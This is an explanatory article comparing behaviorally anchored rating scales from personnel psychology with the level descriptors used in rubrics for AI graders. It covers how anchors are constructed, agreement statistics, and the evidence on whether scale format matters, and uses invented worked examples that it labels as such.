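# Behaviorally anchored rating scales and level-by-level scoring in AI grader rubrics

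## Rating scales, level descriptions and how ratings are judged

A behaviorally anchored rating scale (BARS) is a form for scoring people's work that uses specific examples of behavior to mark the points from poor to excellent. The industrial psychologists Patricia Cain Smith and L. M. Kendall introduced it in 1963, when many of their colleagues thought the usual scales left too much to each rater's taste. The same problem now arises in artificial intelligence, where developers often have one language model score the output of another. They give this AI grader (also called an LLM judge or autorater) a rubric that lists the criteria, which are the qualities to score separately, and often describes work at each score. Whether such descriptions improve the scores is disputed, and psychologists have argued over a closely related question for decades.

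### One reply on three instruments

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her father died on Sunday and she does not know how to tell her children. A grader then has to score the chatbot's reply for empathy from 1 to 5.

The simplest instrument for this is a graphic rating scale, which is a line or row of numbers for one quality, with short labels at most. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early manual on hiring and rating staff, describes a straight line with a few phrases printed beneath it. Raters could mark any point on the line, and a stencil converted the mark to a number. The table compares a minimal version of this scale with two more detailed instruments. All the wording is invented, but the last column is modeled on the empathy rubric in Prometheus-Eval, an open-source package for AI grading. Prometheus-Eval's own example concerns a user who has been through a break-up.

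| Score | Graphic rating scale | Scale with behavioral anchors | AI grader rubric with level descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | excellent | Asks how old the children are, then offers a first sentence she could use with them | Recognizes the user's grief and responds with deep understanding of her situation |
| 4 | | Acknowledges the death and suggests wording for the children, without asking their ages | Recognizes the grief and responds suitably, with a small lapse in depth |
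| 3 | | Writes "I'm sorry for your loss" and goes straight to a numbered list of tips | Recognizes the grief and tries to respond to it, but partly misses the point |
| 2 | | Explains how to register a death and mentions the father once | Shows some awareness of the grief but little understanding |
| 1 | poor | Remarks that everybody loses a parent sooner or later | Ignores the grief or responds insensitively |

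Each entry in the third column is a behavioral anchor, a concrete example of behavior at one point on the scale. The reply being rated will rarely contain that exact behavior, so the rater has to decide whether what the chatbot did is about as good as asking the children's ages or about as poor as the remark about everybody losing a parent.

The fourth column holds level descriptors, which describe in general terms what work at one score level is like. They have the advantage of applying to any reply, but the rater must decide what "deep" and "suitably" mean. The original Prometheus-Eval wording also describes how often a model does something, although the grader sees only one reply. The model acknowledges emotion "intermittently" at level 2, "typically" at level 3 and "consistently" at level 4.

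A third kind of help is the exemplar, a complete piece of work shown to the rater with its score. *EmoS* (2026), a framework for testing emotional intelligence in speech models, uses both descriptors and exemplars. Its descriptor for a score of 2 describes a model that notices the surface emotion but doesn't use it. Its exemplars are sample replies to a user who sighs and asks which of two tasks to do first. In the sample for a score of 1, the model tells this discouraged user in a happy, fast voice that the tasks must be boring.

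Anchors, exemplars and descriptors put different demands on the rater, so a finding about one need not hold for another. An anchor describes one act and leaves the rest of the performance open. An exemplar is a whole performance, so a grader may match on its length, tone or layout even when those features are irrelevant to the criterion. A descriptor avoids both problems but is vaguer than either. If a study adds three scored essays to a prompt and the grader improves, that is evidence for exemplars, but it is little evidence about whether five sentences of description would have done the same.

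AI papers use rating-scale terms loosely, which makes it easy to misapply their results. *PersonalPlan* (2026), a system that plans programming lessons, uses AI graders with what it calls "concrete behavioral descriptions" at scores 5, 3 and 1 and treats 2 and 4 as interpolations. It calls the described points anchors, but a description is an anchor in the psychologists' sense only if it names an act.

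### The usual format of an AI rubric

Several studies of AI graders use the prompt template from *The BiGGen Bench* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests nine capabilities of language models. Each of its 765 items has its own criterion and its own five level descriptions. In one item, a user who wears size 230 in most sneakers asks whether to wear 230 in dress shoes. The criterion is whether the response explains that sizes differ between brands and styles, which is much narrower than "helpfulness".

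*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) prints the template in full. The template starts with directions to the grader, then gives the user's instruction, the response to be scored, and a reference answer labeled as worth a 5. The rubric follows, with the criterion first and then a one-line description of each score from 1 to 5. The grader writes feedback based strictly on the rubric, then gives a whole-number score from 1 to 5.

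The template goes back to *Prometheus* (2023), in which Kim, Shin and colleagues trained an open model specifically to grade. They included a reference answer so that the grader could look for what the response has in common with it, without having to solve the task itself. They put the feedback before the score so that the grader would set out a rationale before committing to a number. They also found that the model's output tended to degenerate without a fixed marker between the feedback and the score.

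The standard format therefore has a descriptor at every level and a single exemplar, at the top level, but it need not include behavioral anchors. The single exemplar carries the risk of surface matching described above. To guard against this, the BiGGen-Bench prompt in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) includes an instruction not to penalize a valid alternative merely for different wording.

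The descriptors also come from different sources than anchors do. For *Prometheus*, the researchers wrote 50 rubrics by hand and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000. For BiGGen-Bench, eighteen co-authors wrote items, GPT-4 added more, and the co-authors checked one another's work. To create the anchors for a BARS, developers collect examples from people who know the job, then have a new group sort them back into the criteria.

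This basic format varies. In Ragas, a toolkit for testing AI applications, the user writes a description for each score, typically from 1 to 5, according to *RubriX* (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, 2026). *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) uses versions of the BiGGen-Bench prompt without the reference answer, and in one of them the grader returns only a number, without feedback. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which documents a family of language models, explains that the models' developers described every level because they wanted to know what each score meant, even though they knew of studies in which graders without such descriptions tracked human judgment better. For some criteria, even human experts could not tell five levels apart, so the developers used two.

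That is a reason to use level descriptors even if they don't produce better scores. But most of the dispute is about whether they do, and "better" has several meanings.

### Agreement, accuracy and the rating errors

Agreement is how closely raters' scores for the same work match each other. Accuracy is how closely scores match an independently set standard, such as expert scores of a scripted performance. The following invented scores for five replies show how much agreement and accuracy can differ.

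| Reply | Expert standard | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fourth | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Fifth | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Raters A and B give the same wrong rating to all five replies. Rater C is right on four and matches A and B only on the third, which C gets wrong. Anyone who chose raters by agreement alone would reject C.

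A and B both show leniency, which means scoring everyone too high on average. Severity is the opposite fault. Both definitions require a correct level to compare against, which researchers often lack. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, reviewed more than 20 articles from three psychology journals and found that the most common test compared the average rating with the midpoint of the scale. They point out that this test assumes average performance is at the midpoint, when employers select and train staff so that it won't be. The test also fails on the invented scores. The expert standard averages 2.4 on a scale with a midpoint of 3, so the test would count the correct scores as severe.

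Central tendency means avoiding the ends of the scale. Saal and colleagues distinguish it from restriction of range, where scores bunch together at any point on the scale. A grader that gives almost every reply a 4 shows restriction of range but not central tendency. The early manual attributed bunching partly to wording. To spread the ratings out, it advised people writing five-phrase scales to make the intermediate phrases closer in meaning to the central phrase than to the extremes.

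Halo occurs when a grader's general impression pulls the scores on separate criteria together. For example, a warm reply to the grieving mother might get a high mark for factual accuracy because it is warm. Researchers in the review broadly agreed on the concept but measured it in four ways. Two of these were correlating the scores on different criteria and checking how little one person's scores varied across criteria. Neither measure alone can distinguish halo from real quality, because good work is often good in several respects.

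A scale can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed* compares Smith and Kendall's behavioral expectation scale (an older name for BARS) with a simpler numerical scale. Raters agreed with each other slightly more when they used the anchored scale, but with the simpler scale they were significantly less lenient and better at telling good performers from poor ones.

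### The statistics in words

Studies of AI graders usually compress the comparison into one number, and the choice of number can decide which grader looks best.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, and Spearman correlation uses only their ranks. Adding a point to every score in one set changes neither, so correlation can't show whether one grader is uniformly more lenient than another.

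Kendall's tau compares how two raters order each pair of replies. It is the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order, with an adjustment for ties. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) chose it in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* because AI graders' scores are often shifted or compressed compared with people's, and they wanted a measure that these differences would not affect.

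Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement between raters with the disagreement expected if scores were assigned at random. It is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for random scoring, and below 0 when raters disagree systematically. It can handle more than two raters. Yamauchi and colleagues apply it to five scores sampled from the same grader for the same reply, so their alpha measures a grader's consistency with itself. A grader can be consistent without closely matching human scores. With the full template, GPT-4o reached an alpha of 0.91, but its scores correlated with human scores at only 0.67.

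Weighted kappa also corrects for chance, and it penalizes large gaps more than small ones. In the common quadratic form, a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. For Rater A against the experts, the average squared gap is 1. Pairing their scores at random would give an average of 3.08, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1/3.08, or 0.68.

| Compared with the expert standard | Rater A | Rater C |
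|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Kendall's tau | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.68 | 0.91 |

A does better on correlation and tau, despite never giving a correct score, while C does better on alpha and kappa. Which pair of measures to rely on depends on how the scores will be used. A developer who only wants to rank chatbots can use A without any loss. But a developer who releases every reply scored 4 or higher would, using A, release a reply that the experts scored 3.

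Real graders also come close to the correct level much more often than they match it exactly. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Gemini-3-Flash score 100 synthetic chatbot conversations on four graded criteria. Depending on the criterion, it chose the correct level in 38 to 58% of cases and came within one level in 85 to 93%.

In this literature, "accuracy" usually means agreement with a set of human scores. Paramasivam and Rajkumar, for instance, treat the level nearest to the human raters' average as correct. If the raters were lenient, a grader that is accurate by this standard will be lenient too.

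### How the two traditions are related

AI researchers mostly credit education, rather than BARS, as the source of their rubrics. Huynh and colleagues say they borrow the term "rubric" from education. They follow Susan Brookhart, a writer on educational assessment, in defining it as criteria plus descriptions of performance levels. Rao and Callison-Burch also use Brookhart's definition. They recommend "clear behavioral anchors" for graded criteria and draw their defaults from educational testing and psychometrics, the science of mental measurement. BiGGen-Bench instead cites research on how to conduct interviews as its inspiration.

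The acronym BARS does not always stand for "behaviorally anchored rating scale." *coTherapist* (2026) describes a small model meant to support mental health professionals and scores it with T-BARS, the Therapist Behavior Rating Scale. The scale's stated sources are clinical supervision, counseling research and psychotherapy assessment.

The two traditions overlapped early on. The Educational Testing Service, an American testing organization, published Sprecher (1965), *Clarifying Anchored Rating Scales Based on Performance Incidents*, on scales of the kind Smith and Kendall had proposed. But Sprecher wrote about rating engineers, and one bulletin does not show that school rubrics, and later AI prompts, developed from personnel rating scales, so BARS is best treated as a precedent for AI rubrics rather than their proven origin.

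Staff appraisal has limits as a precedent for AI grading. A supervisor filling in a yearly appraisal judges months of conduct, largely from memory, while an AI grader can read the whole reply as it scores. People who rate staff have also sometimes helped build the scale they use, and the comparison with the simpler numerical scale suggests that anchors may lose some of their value when raters had no part in making them. An AI grader nearly always works from a rubric that someone else wrote.

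## The case for anchoring every level in observable behavior

Advocates of behavioral anchors blame much of the disagreement between raters on vocabulary. One supervisor may call work "good" if it has no mistakes, while another may reserve the word for work that the whole team should copy. The two can watch the same employee, agree on everything she did, and still give her a 5 and a 3. *Rating Scales and Shared Meaning*, a short note on questionnaires, makes the general point that people can interpret a category label only through their own understanding of it. Without clear shared definitions, people tend to use a scale's categories in their own ways.

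In 1963, Smith and Kendall proposed marking the scale with examples of behavior, written in the language of the people who would use it. A supervisor deciding between a 3 and a 5 then compares the employee's conduct with the same examples that every other supervisor uses. Supervisors may still disagree, but each can point to the example they had in mind, which is hard to do when a level is labeled only "good".

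Anchors also show raters what to look for. Psychologists developed such scales to encourage raters to observe behavior more accurately, according to *Questionnaire Construction Manual Annex* (Babbitt and Nystrom, 1989), a survey of research for the US Army. A supervisor rating "responsibility" must first decide what counts as evidence of it, and anchors leave her less to decide.

The argument depends on raters disagreeing mainly about standards, because an anchor cannot settle a dispute about what the employee actually did. It also depends on raters interpreting the examples more consistently than they interpret "good". Smith and Kendall did not take this consistency for granted, and much of the work of building their kind of scale is finding examples that people interpret the same way.

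### Anchors worded as expectations

Smith and Kendall worded their anchors as predictions of what an employee "could be expected to" do, whether or not she had ever done it. Babbitt and Nystrom reserve the name "behavioral expectation scale" for forms with this wording, although other writers use it for any BARS.

Suppose a manager has to rate the empathy of a volunteer who answers messages at a family helpline. The top anchor describes someone who could be expected to ask a bereaved mother how old her children are before suggesting what to tell them. No bereaved mother has written in during this volunteer's shifts, so if the anchor described a past event, the manager would have nothing to compare it with. Because it describes an expectation, she can reason from what she has seen. He once asked a divorcing father about his son's age and school before giving any advice. This suggests that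 he tends to learn about the children before advising a parent, so he would probably do something similar with a bereaved mother.

This inference makes the form much more widely usable, since no scale can list every act a rater might witness. But it also weakens the claim that the rater is only reporting behavior. A manager who likes the volunteer will tend to predict good things of him, so halo can enter the ratings. Babbitt and Nystrom count the need to predict as a weakness of the format. They add that when raters must recall performance over a long period, behavioral scales may measure traits as well as behavior.

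An AI grader that can see the whole reply usually only needs to compare what the chatbot did with the behavior described at each level, without predicting what the chatbot would do on another day.

### How developers build the scale

Smith and Kendall's procedure had six steps, but later researchers changed the details so often that studies of BARS are hard to compare. People who know the job usually start by naming the criteria, which psychologists call dimensions, and tend to arrive at between 5 and 12. For engineers, Sprecher instead used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of ratings that rise and fall together, to break a general rating into separate components.

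Next, the developers collect critical incidents, which are short accounts of notably effective or ineffective actions and their circumstances. For example, "stayed on the line with a crying caller until her sister arrived" is an incident, but "is considerate" is not. Developers typically start with hundreds of incidents, sometimes more than 1,000.

The third step is retranslation, named after the practice of checking a translation by having a second translator turn it back into the original language. A new group of people receives the list of dimensions and the incidents in mixed order, and sorts each incident into the dimension it seems to illustrate. If too few of them choose the same dimension, the developers discard the incident. Babbitt and Nystrom found that researchers usually required between 60% and 80% agreement, often 80%, and that some did not report a threshold. The same percentage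 is a stricter test when there are more dimensions, because random sorting would place half the incidents correctly with two dimensions but only a tenth with ten.

In the fourth step, judges rate how good or bad each surviving incident is. The mean of their ratings sets the incident's position on the scale, and the standard deviation measures how much they disagreed. Some developers have used a scale from 0.00 for "undesirable" to 9.00 for "highly desirable", so an incident can fall between whole numbers.

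The developers then choose incidents to serve as anchors. They want incidents with a small standard deviation, but also want them spread along the whole scale. One group of researchers recommended an incident for every interval. Finally, the developers print the scale, usually as a vertical line with each anchor beside its position.

Babbitt and Nystrom reprint a finished example, which Motowidlo and Borman published in 1977 to measure the morale of army units. Motowidlo and Borman started with 1,163 examples of morale and built scales for eight dimensions. With one anchor at each of nine points, the eight scales would hold 72 anchors, or about one for every sixteen examples. On the scale for effort, the anchor at 9 describes mechanics who found their own assembly error, reported it, and asked for the hangar to open over the weekend so they could still deliver on Monday. At 2, soldiers sign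 out weapons for cleaning and sit around talking until it is time to return them. At 5, the men did their jobs and kept busy but did not push for top performance. This anchor is much vaguer and closer to a level descriptor than to an incident, because it mentions no occasion or particular act.

### Six incidents for an empathy scale

The five empathy anchors given earlier for the grieving mother's chatbot were made up. Suppose developers test them by adding a sixth incident and asking 20 sorters to assign each of the six to one of four criteria: empathy, practical help, factual accuracy or clarity. Ten other people then rate how much empathy each incident shows, from 1 to 5. The developers keep an incident if at least 60% of the sorters chose empathy and the standard deviation of the ratings is no more than 0.75. All the numbers are invented.

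| What the chatbot did | Sorters who chose empathy | Mean | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked how old the children were, then offered a first sentence for them | 85% | 4.8 | 0.40 | Kept |
| Acknowledged the death and suggested wording, without asking ages | 70% | 3.9 | 0.54 | Kept |
| Wrote "I'm sorry for your loss" and went straight to a numbered list of tips | 90% | 3.0 | 1.18 | Dropped: judges disagreed |
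| Told the mother she must be sad, then turned to funeral costs | 80% | 2.3 | 0.90 | Dropped: judges disagreed |
| Explained how to register a death and mentioned the father once | 45% | 2.0 | 0.63 | Dropped: sorters disagreed |
| Remarked that everybody loses a parent sooner or later | 95% | 1.1 | 0.30 | Kept |

The incident about registering a death shows why the procedure needs retranslation as well as scaling. The judges agreed quite well that it deserved about a 2 for empathy, but most sorters took it as an example of practical help. Used as an anchor, it might lead raters to mark a reply down for empathy just because it was practical. In a real project it would never have reached the judges. The table includes its ratings only for comparison.

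The condolence followed by a list of tips failed for a different reason. Almost everyone saw that it was about empathy, but the ten ratings ranged from 1 to 5 (1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5). Some judges may have given credit for the condolence, while others saw a stock phrase. The mean of 3.0 makes it look like an ideal midpoint, but only two of the ten judges rated it 3.

The surviving anchors are at 4.8, 3.9 and 1.1, so there is no anchor between a fairly good reply and a terrible one. Raising the sorting cut-off to 80% would also remove the anchor at 3.9, leaving only those at 4.8 and 1.1.

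### Why the middle anchors disappear

Real developers have the same trouble. They discard incidents when the standard deviation of the judges' ratings is above a set limit, and the incidents that judges disagree about tend to lie in the middle of the scale. Babbitt and Nystrom trace the expectation scale to the attitude scales of the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, and note that judges of such scales struggle to tell moderate items apart.

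Part of the effect is arithmetical. For ratings from 1 to 5 with mean m, the standard deviation cannot exceed the square root of (m − 1)(5 − m). This limit is 2 when the mean is 3 but only 0.62 when the mean is 1.1, so an incident that averages 1.1 always passes a cut-off of 0.75. A single cut-off is therefore much easier to meet at the ends of the scale than in the middle, even if the judges understand every incident equally well.

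The published criticism concerns how judges rate the incidents. Some researchers suggested that judges compare incidents with one another instead of giving each one a number in isolation. Landy and Barnes (1979) tried both methods and found that paired comparisons gave the middle anchors lower variances and the end anchors higher variances than direct ratings did. Babbitt and Nystrom conclude that paired comparisons may be a way to get more anchors for the center of the scale.

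In a paired comparison, a judge sees two incidents and picks the one that shows more empathy. Disagreement among judges helps locate the incidents on the scale. If half the judges pick each, the two belong at the same point. If 75% pick one, a common version of Thurstone's model places it higher by 0.67 standard deviations of the difference between the two impressions. The drawback is the labor, since six incidents make 15 pairs but 40 make 780. Babbitt and Nystrom also warn that comparisons can confuse respondents with more than ten items.

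This criticism matters a great deal to the case for anchors because raters rarely need help recognizing a terrible reply. They are more likely to hesitate between a 3 and a 4, where the standard-deviation rule leaves them with the fewest examples. Developers can loosen the rule and include middle anchors that people interpret differently, or keep it and leave the middle levels to each rater's judgment.

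Even anchors that pass both tests may not form a cumulative scale, in which anyone who reaches a high level also passes the lower ones. Kafry, Zedeck and Jacobs (1976) shuffled the anchors from their scales into a checklist, which raters then used to judge one person. The answers did not show a strong cumulative order. Babbitt and Nystrom point out that the people who built the scales had judged the incidents without any particular person in mind, and that none of the raters had helped build the scales. So the two groups may well have understood the same sentences differently, which is the problem that anchors were supposed to solve.

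### The same argument for AI graders

The case for anchors in AI rubrics is similar, but the concern is the language model's habits instead of the supervisor's taste. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model given only a loose definition of a quality falls back on its own definition. Behavioral anchors leave less room for that. The paper cites research in which definitions that did not match the model's own shifted its ratings without lowering its reported confidence, so a developer could not find the errors by looking for low-confidence scores. The same research weakens the paper's case, because extra detail in the prompt corrected only a fraction of the errors.

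*PersonalPlan* raises another concern, citing earlier findings that vague rubrics make AI graders sensitive to superficial features such as an answer's length and keywords from a user's profile. A lesson plan that keeps repeating "Python" may seem well suited to a Python programmer even if nothing else in it is tailored to them. A rubric that describes what a suitable plan does gives the grader something else to check.

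Anchoring has a slightly different aim with an AI grader, which is to make the grader's standard the one the developer intended. Smith and Kendall wanted many raters to share one standard, while a single AI grader already applies its own standard quite consistently. When Kocielnik and colleagues ran GPT-4o twice on the same material, weighted kappa between the runs ranged from 0.92 to 1.00 across criteria.

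### Examples from the operating room

Kocielnik and colleagues, who cite the BARS literature, score what senior surgeons say to trainees during operations. They use six criteria: encouragement, urgency, actionability, timeliness, clarity and reflection. Each has a definition and examples at scores 1, 3 and 5. For actionability, one example of a 1 is "Be more careful", a 3 is "Adjust your grip", and a 5 is "Move your needle holder 2 cm forward". Since the grader scores one remark at a time, each example is both an anchor for its score and a complete sample of what the grader scores.

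Some of the construction resembles Smith and Kendall's. The researchers used 4,210 real remarks as a stock of incidents, but they had GPT-4o name the criteria. In each of five separate sessions, it read 50 remarks and proposed criteria with anchors. GPT-4o then scored all the remarks on every proposed criterion, and the researchers grouped the criteria that had similar patterns of scores. All five sessions produced some form of clarity, but four of those versions had scores much like those for actionability, so the researchers put them in that group.

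Clustering partly replaces retranslation, because it finds criteria that overlap, but it does not test whether an individual example belongs to one criterion. Several examples would probably have failed such a test. The complaint that something "should have been even further distal" marks the lowest score for both actionability and timeliness, and a nearly identical sentence marks the lowest score for urgency. "Good." is a 3 for encouragement and a 1 for clarity. Sorters who had to choose one criterion would have disagreed about these remarks, and Smith and Kendall's rules would have excluded the remarks as examples. Reusing them isn't necessarily a mistake here, since every remark gets a score on every criterion.

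No panel of judges rated the examples either, so they have no means or standard deviations. The paper uses "Do you see where the pelvic bone is now?" to illustrate a 3 on reflection, but it also lists almost the same question among remarks that scored highly on reflection. A scaling step is designed to catch this kind of ambiguity.

In a small human check, two raters with surgical knowledge scored 30 remarks. When both gave the same score and GPT-4o gave a different one, the remark could become a new example in the rubric. This amounts to scaling with two judges, except that the researchers selected examples the grader had got wrong instead of examples everyone found clear. That may be more useful for an AI grader, because the new examples cover cases where its scores differ from human ones.

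On 30 further remarks, agreement between GPT-4o and the averaged human scores ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.54 for timeliness to 0.79 for actionability. The two human raters also agreed least on timeliness, at 0.44. Timeliness depends on whether a remark came during the action or after it, but GPT-4o received only a single transcribed line, without video or timing. The anchors could not help much because they describe behavior that this input did not show.

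Agreement on the other criteria was good for both human raters and GPT-4o, but it is hard to attribute this to the anchors. The human raters had practiced on other examples and discussed their disagreements, and nobody scored the remarks without anchors for comparison.

Two other models applied the same rubric to all 4,210 remarks, which tested more directly whether the anchors gave raters a shared standard. Mean kappa with GPT-4o was 0.53 for Mistral Small 3.2 and 0.60 for Qwen3-Next, and about 90% of their scores were within one point of GPT-4o's. For encouragement, however, Mistral's kappa was only 0.25. Kocielnik and colleagues think the models may still interpret some criteria differently, and advise a new check against human raters whenever the scoring model changes. The anchors therefore did not eliminate differences between the models' standards, and measuring how much they reduced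 those differences would require a run with bare numbers.

### Three described levels, or a scale for every question

*PersonalPlan* describes only scores 1, 3 and 5, which saves writing and avoids fine distinctions that its authors might be unable to express. It also assumes that a 4 is halfway between the descriptions of 3 and 5, an assumption that a scaling step would have tested. On the three parts of its personalization score, a plan gets a 5 if it meets all the stated conditions, a 3 if it fails one, and a 1 if it fails two or more. For these parts, the grader mostly counts failures and doesn't need to interpolate between scores.

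Some of its criteria are easy to observe. For the one on teaching order, a grader can check on the page whether the plan probes what the learner knows before explaining, explains before asking the learner to apply the material, and lets the learner try before giving feedback.

The developers tested the finished graders on a pilot of 100 cases that two graduate students had also scored on the personalization criteria. They did not collect incidents or use sorters. They would accept the graders only if kappa with the human raters reached at least 0.65 and two further agreement measures also passed set minimums. This is a sensible requirement for a scoring system, but it tests the grader as a whole rather than each anchor. A confusing description of a 3 could go unnoticed if most of the plans in the pilot were clearly good or clearly bad.

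A third design gives each question its own scale, as BiGGen-Bench does. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model playing a person behaves in line with the personality it claims. The model answers 18 open questions about concrete behavior, and an AI grader scores each answer on five levels written for that question. On one question about assertiveness, someone at level 1 follows others throughout and almost never states a view. At level 3 they state a view but leave the decision to others, and at level 5 they push for their preference and keep trying to persuade people who disagree.

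This wording is close to Smith and Kendall's expectations because "almost never" describes a habit, as the frequency words in Prometheus-Eval do. The levels also benefit from describing what people do in the specific situation in the question, while an anchor for assertiveness in general would have to cover everything from family dinners to salary negotiations.

Zhang and colleagues also require the grader to cite three to five passages from the answer as evidence and tell it not to reward length or vivid writing. An answer that fits only the low levels can get no more than a 2. Before giving a middling-to-high score, the grader must look for signs that the answer falls short of the high levels. It may give scores with one decimal place, and the final score is the average of three calls.

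When two other models regraded the answers, the study's reported correlations changed by only 0.019 on average. This is reassuring about the study's conclusions, but agreement on individual answers would be a stronger result, because averaging can hide disagreements.

The table sets the three designs beside Smith and Kendall's steps.

| Step | Surgical feedback | *PersonalPlan* | Persona consistency |
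|---|---|---|---|
| Name the criteria | GPT-4o proposed them and clustering reduced them to six | The developers chose them, partly from earlier work | The researchers took six from a personality questionnaire |
| Collect incidents | 4,210 real remarks | None reported | None reported |
| Retranslation | None; clustering compared whole criteria | None reported | None reported |
| Scale by mean and spread | None; two raters helped to add examples | None reported | None reported |
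| Choose anchors | Definitions and examples at 1, 3 and 5 | Descriptions at 1, 3 and 5 | One description per level for each question |
| Lay out the scale | All six criteria in one prompt | A separate call for each part of a criterion | A separate scale in the prompt for each question |

All three kept the format of an anchored scale but left out the steps that test how people read the individual anchors. Smith and Kendall's argument is therefore risky support for them, because it depended on those steps to show that an example meant the same thing to different people. Checking a grader's final scores against human ones is a reasonable alternative, and may be the more important test for a developer, but a failed check gives little indication of which anchor to rewrite.

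A rubric author could gather much of the missing evidence with little effort. For the assertiveness question, the author could shuffle the five descriptions and ask a few people who had not seen the scale to put them in order. If they kept swapping levels 3 and 4, the author would know to rewrite those two descriptions before any grader used them.

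## The case that the format of the scale matters little

By the mid-1970s, psychologists had compared BARS with easier-to-build scales often enough to ask whether collecting, sorting and judging hundreds of incidents was worth the effort. Four reviews published between 1975 and 1981 found little to justify the extra work. Skeptics came to hold that raters do about as well with a plain scale, provided the form names sensible criteria and explains them.

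### Four reviews

Donald Schwab, Herbert Heneman and Thomas DeCotiis wrote the earliest review in 1975, twelve years after BARS was introduced. They examined research on how BARS affected leniency, agreement between raters, and raters' tendency to score all the criteria alike. They found no consistent advantage over other scales.

Frank Landy and James Farr reviewed much more research in 1980. Landy later recalled that they had considered hundreds of articles from the previous 30 years on all aspects of performance rating, including format. According to *When Rating Format Induces Different Rating*, a later paper on the same question, they found no unequivocal evidence in favor of any format. They concluded, however, that ratings became no more reliable with more than five categories, and less reliable with fewer than three or more than nine.

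Rick Jacobs, Ditsa Kafry and Sheldon Zedeck also published a review in 1980, which concentrated on BARS. They judged it by its practical use to an employer and by the statistics of the ratings, and found it generally no better than the alternatives on the statistics. The National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991), an American report on appraisal and merit pay, counts their review among several that reached a consensus that format has very little effect on the measurement quality of ratings as long as the criteria and the anchors are clearly defined. The report uses "anchor" loosely, for numbers and adjectives as well as examples of behavior, so this condition does not require BARS, though it does rule out vague forms.

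Kingstrom and Bass (1981) looked at studies that compared BARS with another format and also found little difference in the results. But they noted that in some of these studies, the researchers had used the BARS procedure to produce the criteria for both formats, which makes it harder to say what the comparison tested.

### The turn to the rater's thinking

Landy and Farr thought psychologists should stop studying formats for a while and study raters instead. They sketched a model of how a rating comes about, and Jack Feldman published a simpler one in 1981. As Pulakos summarizes Feldman's model in her doctoral dissertation, *The Interactive Effects of Format and Training on Performance Appraisal Accuracy*, a rater has to notice relevant conduct, store it, recall it when the form is due, and combine it into a judgment. To store it, the rater puts the person in a category, which then influences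 what the rater notices and remembers about that person.

This would explain why the form matters so little. Suppose the helpline manager decided in March that a volunteer was caring. By December she has forgotten most of his conversations, but she still has the impression. She will report what a caring volunteer probably did if the form lists specific acts, and the impression itself if the form has a line from "poor" to "excellent", so the two ratings will be much the same. The National Research Council cites research that suggests this, including a 1987 study in which Walter Borman found that supervisors thought about performance more in broad terms, such as "initiative and hard work", than in terms of particular tasks.

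The explanation depends on the delay between seeing the work and rating it, so it has much less force for an AI grader.

Ilgen, Barnes-Farrell and McKellin (1993), in *Performance Appraisal Process Research in the 1980s*, credit Landy and Farr, along with Feldman, with redirecting the field from scales to raters' thinking. Research on rating forms became scarce. Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues (2012) point out in *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology* that employers took up 360-degree feedback, in which bosses, peers and subordinates all rate the same person, just as psychologists were losing interest in improving the forms it uses.

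By 1991 the new approach had disappointed people too, and the National Research Council described a further shift, toward the circumstances in which people rate. In one set of US Navy interviews, most raters said they considered the consequences of a high or low rating before they filled in the form. They then filled it in to get the outcome they wanted, such as a promotion for someone who deserved it. Better anchors can't fix this, because a rater who inflates a score on purpose may already understand what each score means.

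### What the extra work buys

Building a BARS takes a lot of work, starting with collecting incidents. One project on military officers, which used the incident method that BARS builds on, collected and analyzed more than 3,000 incidents. Two or three groups of employees often have to review the material as well. Some of this work may have to be repeated for each new setting, since Borman and Vallon concluded in *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed* that a scale moved to a new setting may suffer because some anchors do not fit there.

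The National Research Council found no compelling evidence that behavioral scales offer a meaningful gain over other scales developed with the same care. It did note that managers in a chain of department stores who helped build behavioral scales felt they better understood which conduct mattered. But that benefit goes to the people who build the scale, so an employer could get it from a good workshop and then use a simpler rating form.

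The argument that behaviorally anchored scales take too much effort to develop is weaker for AI rubrics, because a language model can draft five level descriptors in seconds. Testing how people read them takes much longer.

Skeptics also argue that any benefit of BARS comes from the criteria rather than the anchors. Suppose a helpline charity rates its volunteers on "attitude". It collects incidents, finds that they fall under listening, practical help and follow-up, and writes anchors for each. The ratings improve. The anchors may have caused the improvement, or replacing one vague word with three defined criteria may have been enough. To find out, the charity could give a second group of managers the same criteria and definitions with a plain 1-to-5 scale and no anchors. If those managers rate as well as the first group, the improvement came from the criteria.

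Some of the studies that Kingstrom and Bass criticized used this design. The National Research Council treats it as a serious weakness because it compares two ways of presenting a scale instead of two ways of making one. It is still the right design for testing whether anchors help, but it understates the value of the BARS procedure as a whole, since the plain scale uses criteria that the procedure produced. An employer who read "no difference" and skipped the whole procedure would lose those criteria. The employer could safely skip only the later work of scaling the incidents and choosing anchors from them.

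There is also evidence that anchors add something beyond the criteria. In *Behavior-Based Versus Trait-Oriented Performance Ratings* (1975), 23 US Navy officers rated their subordinates, and the anchored form did somewhat better on three of four measures than a form with the same criteria and definitions but no anchors.

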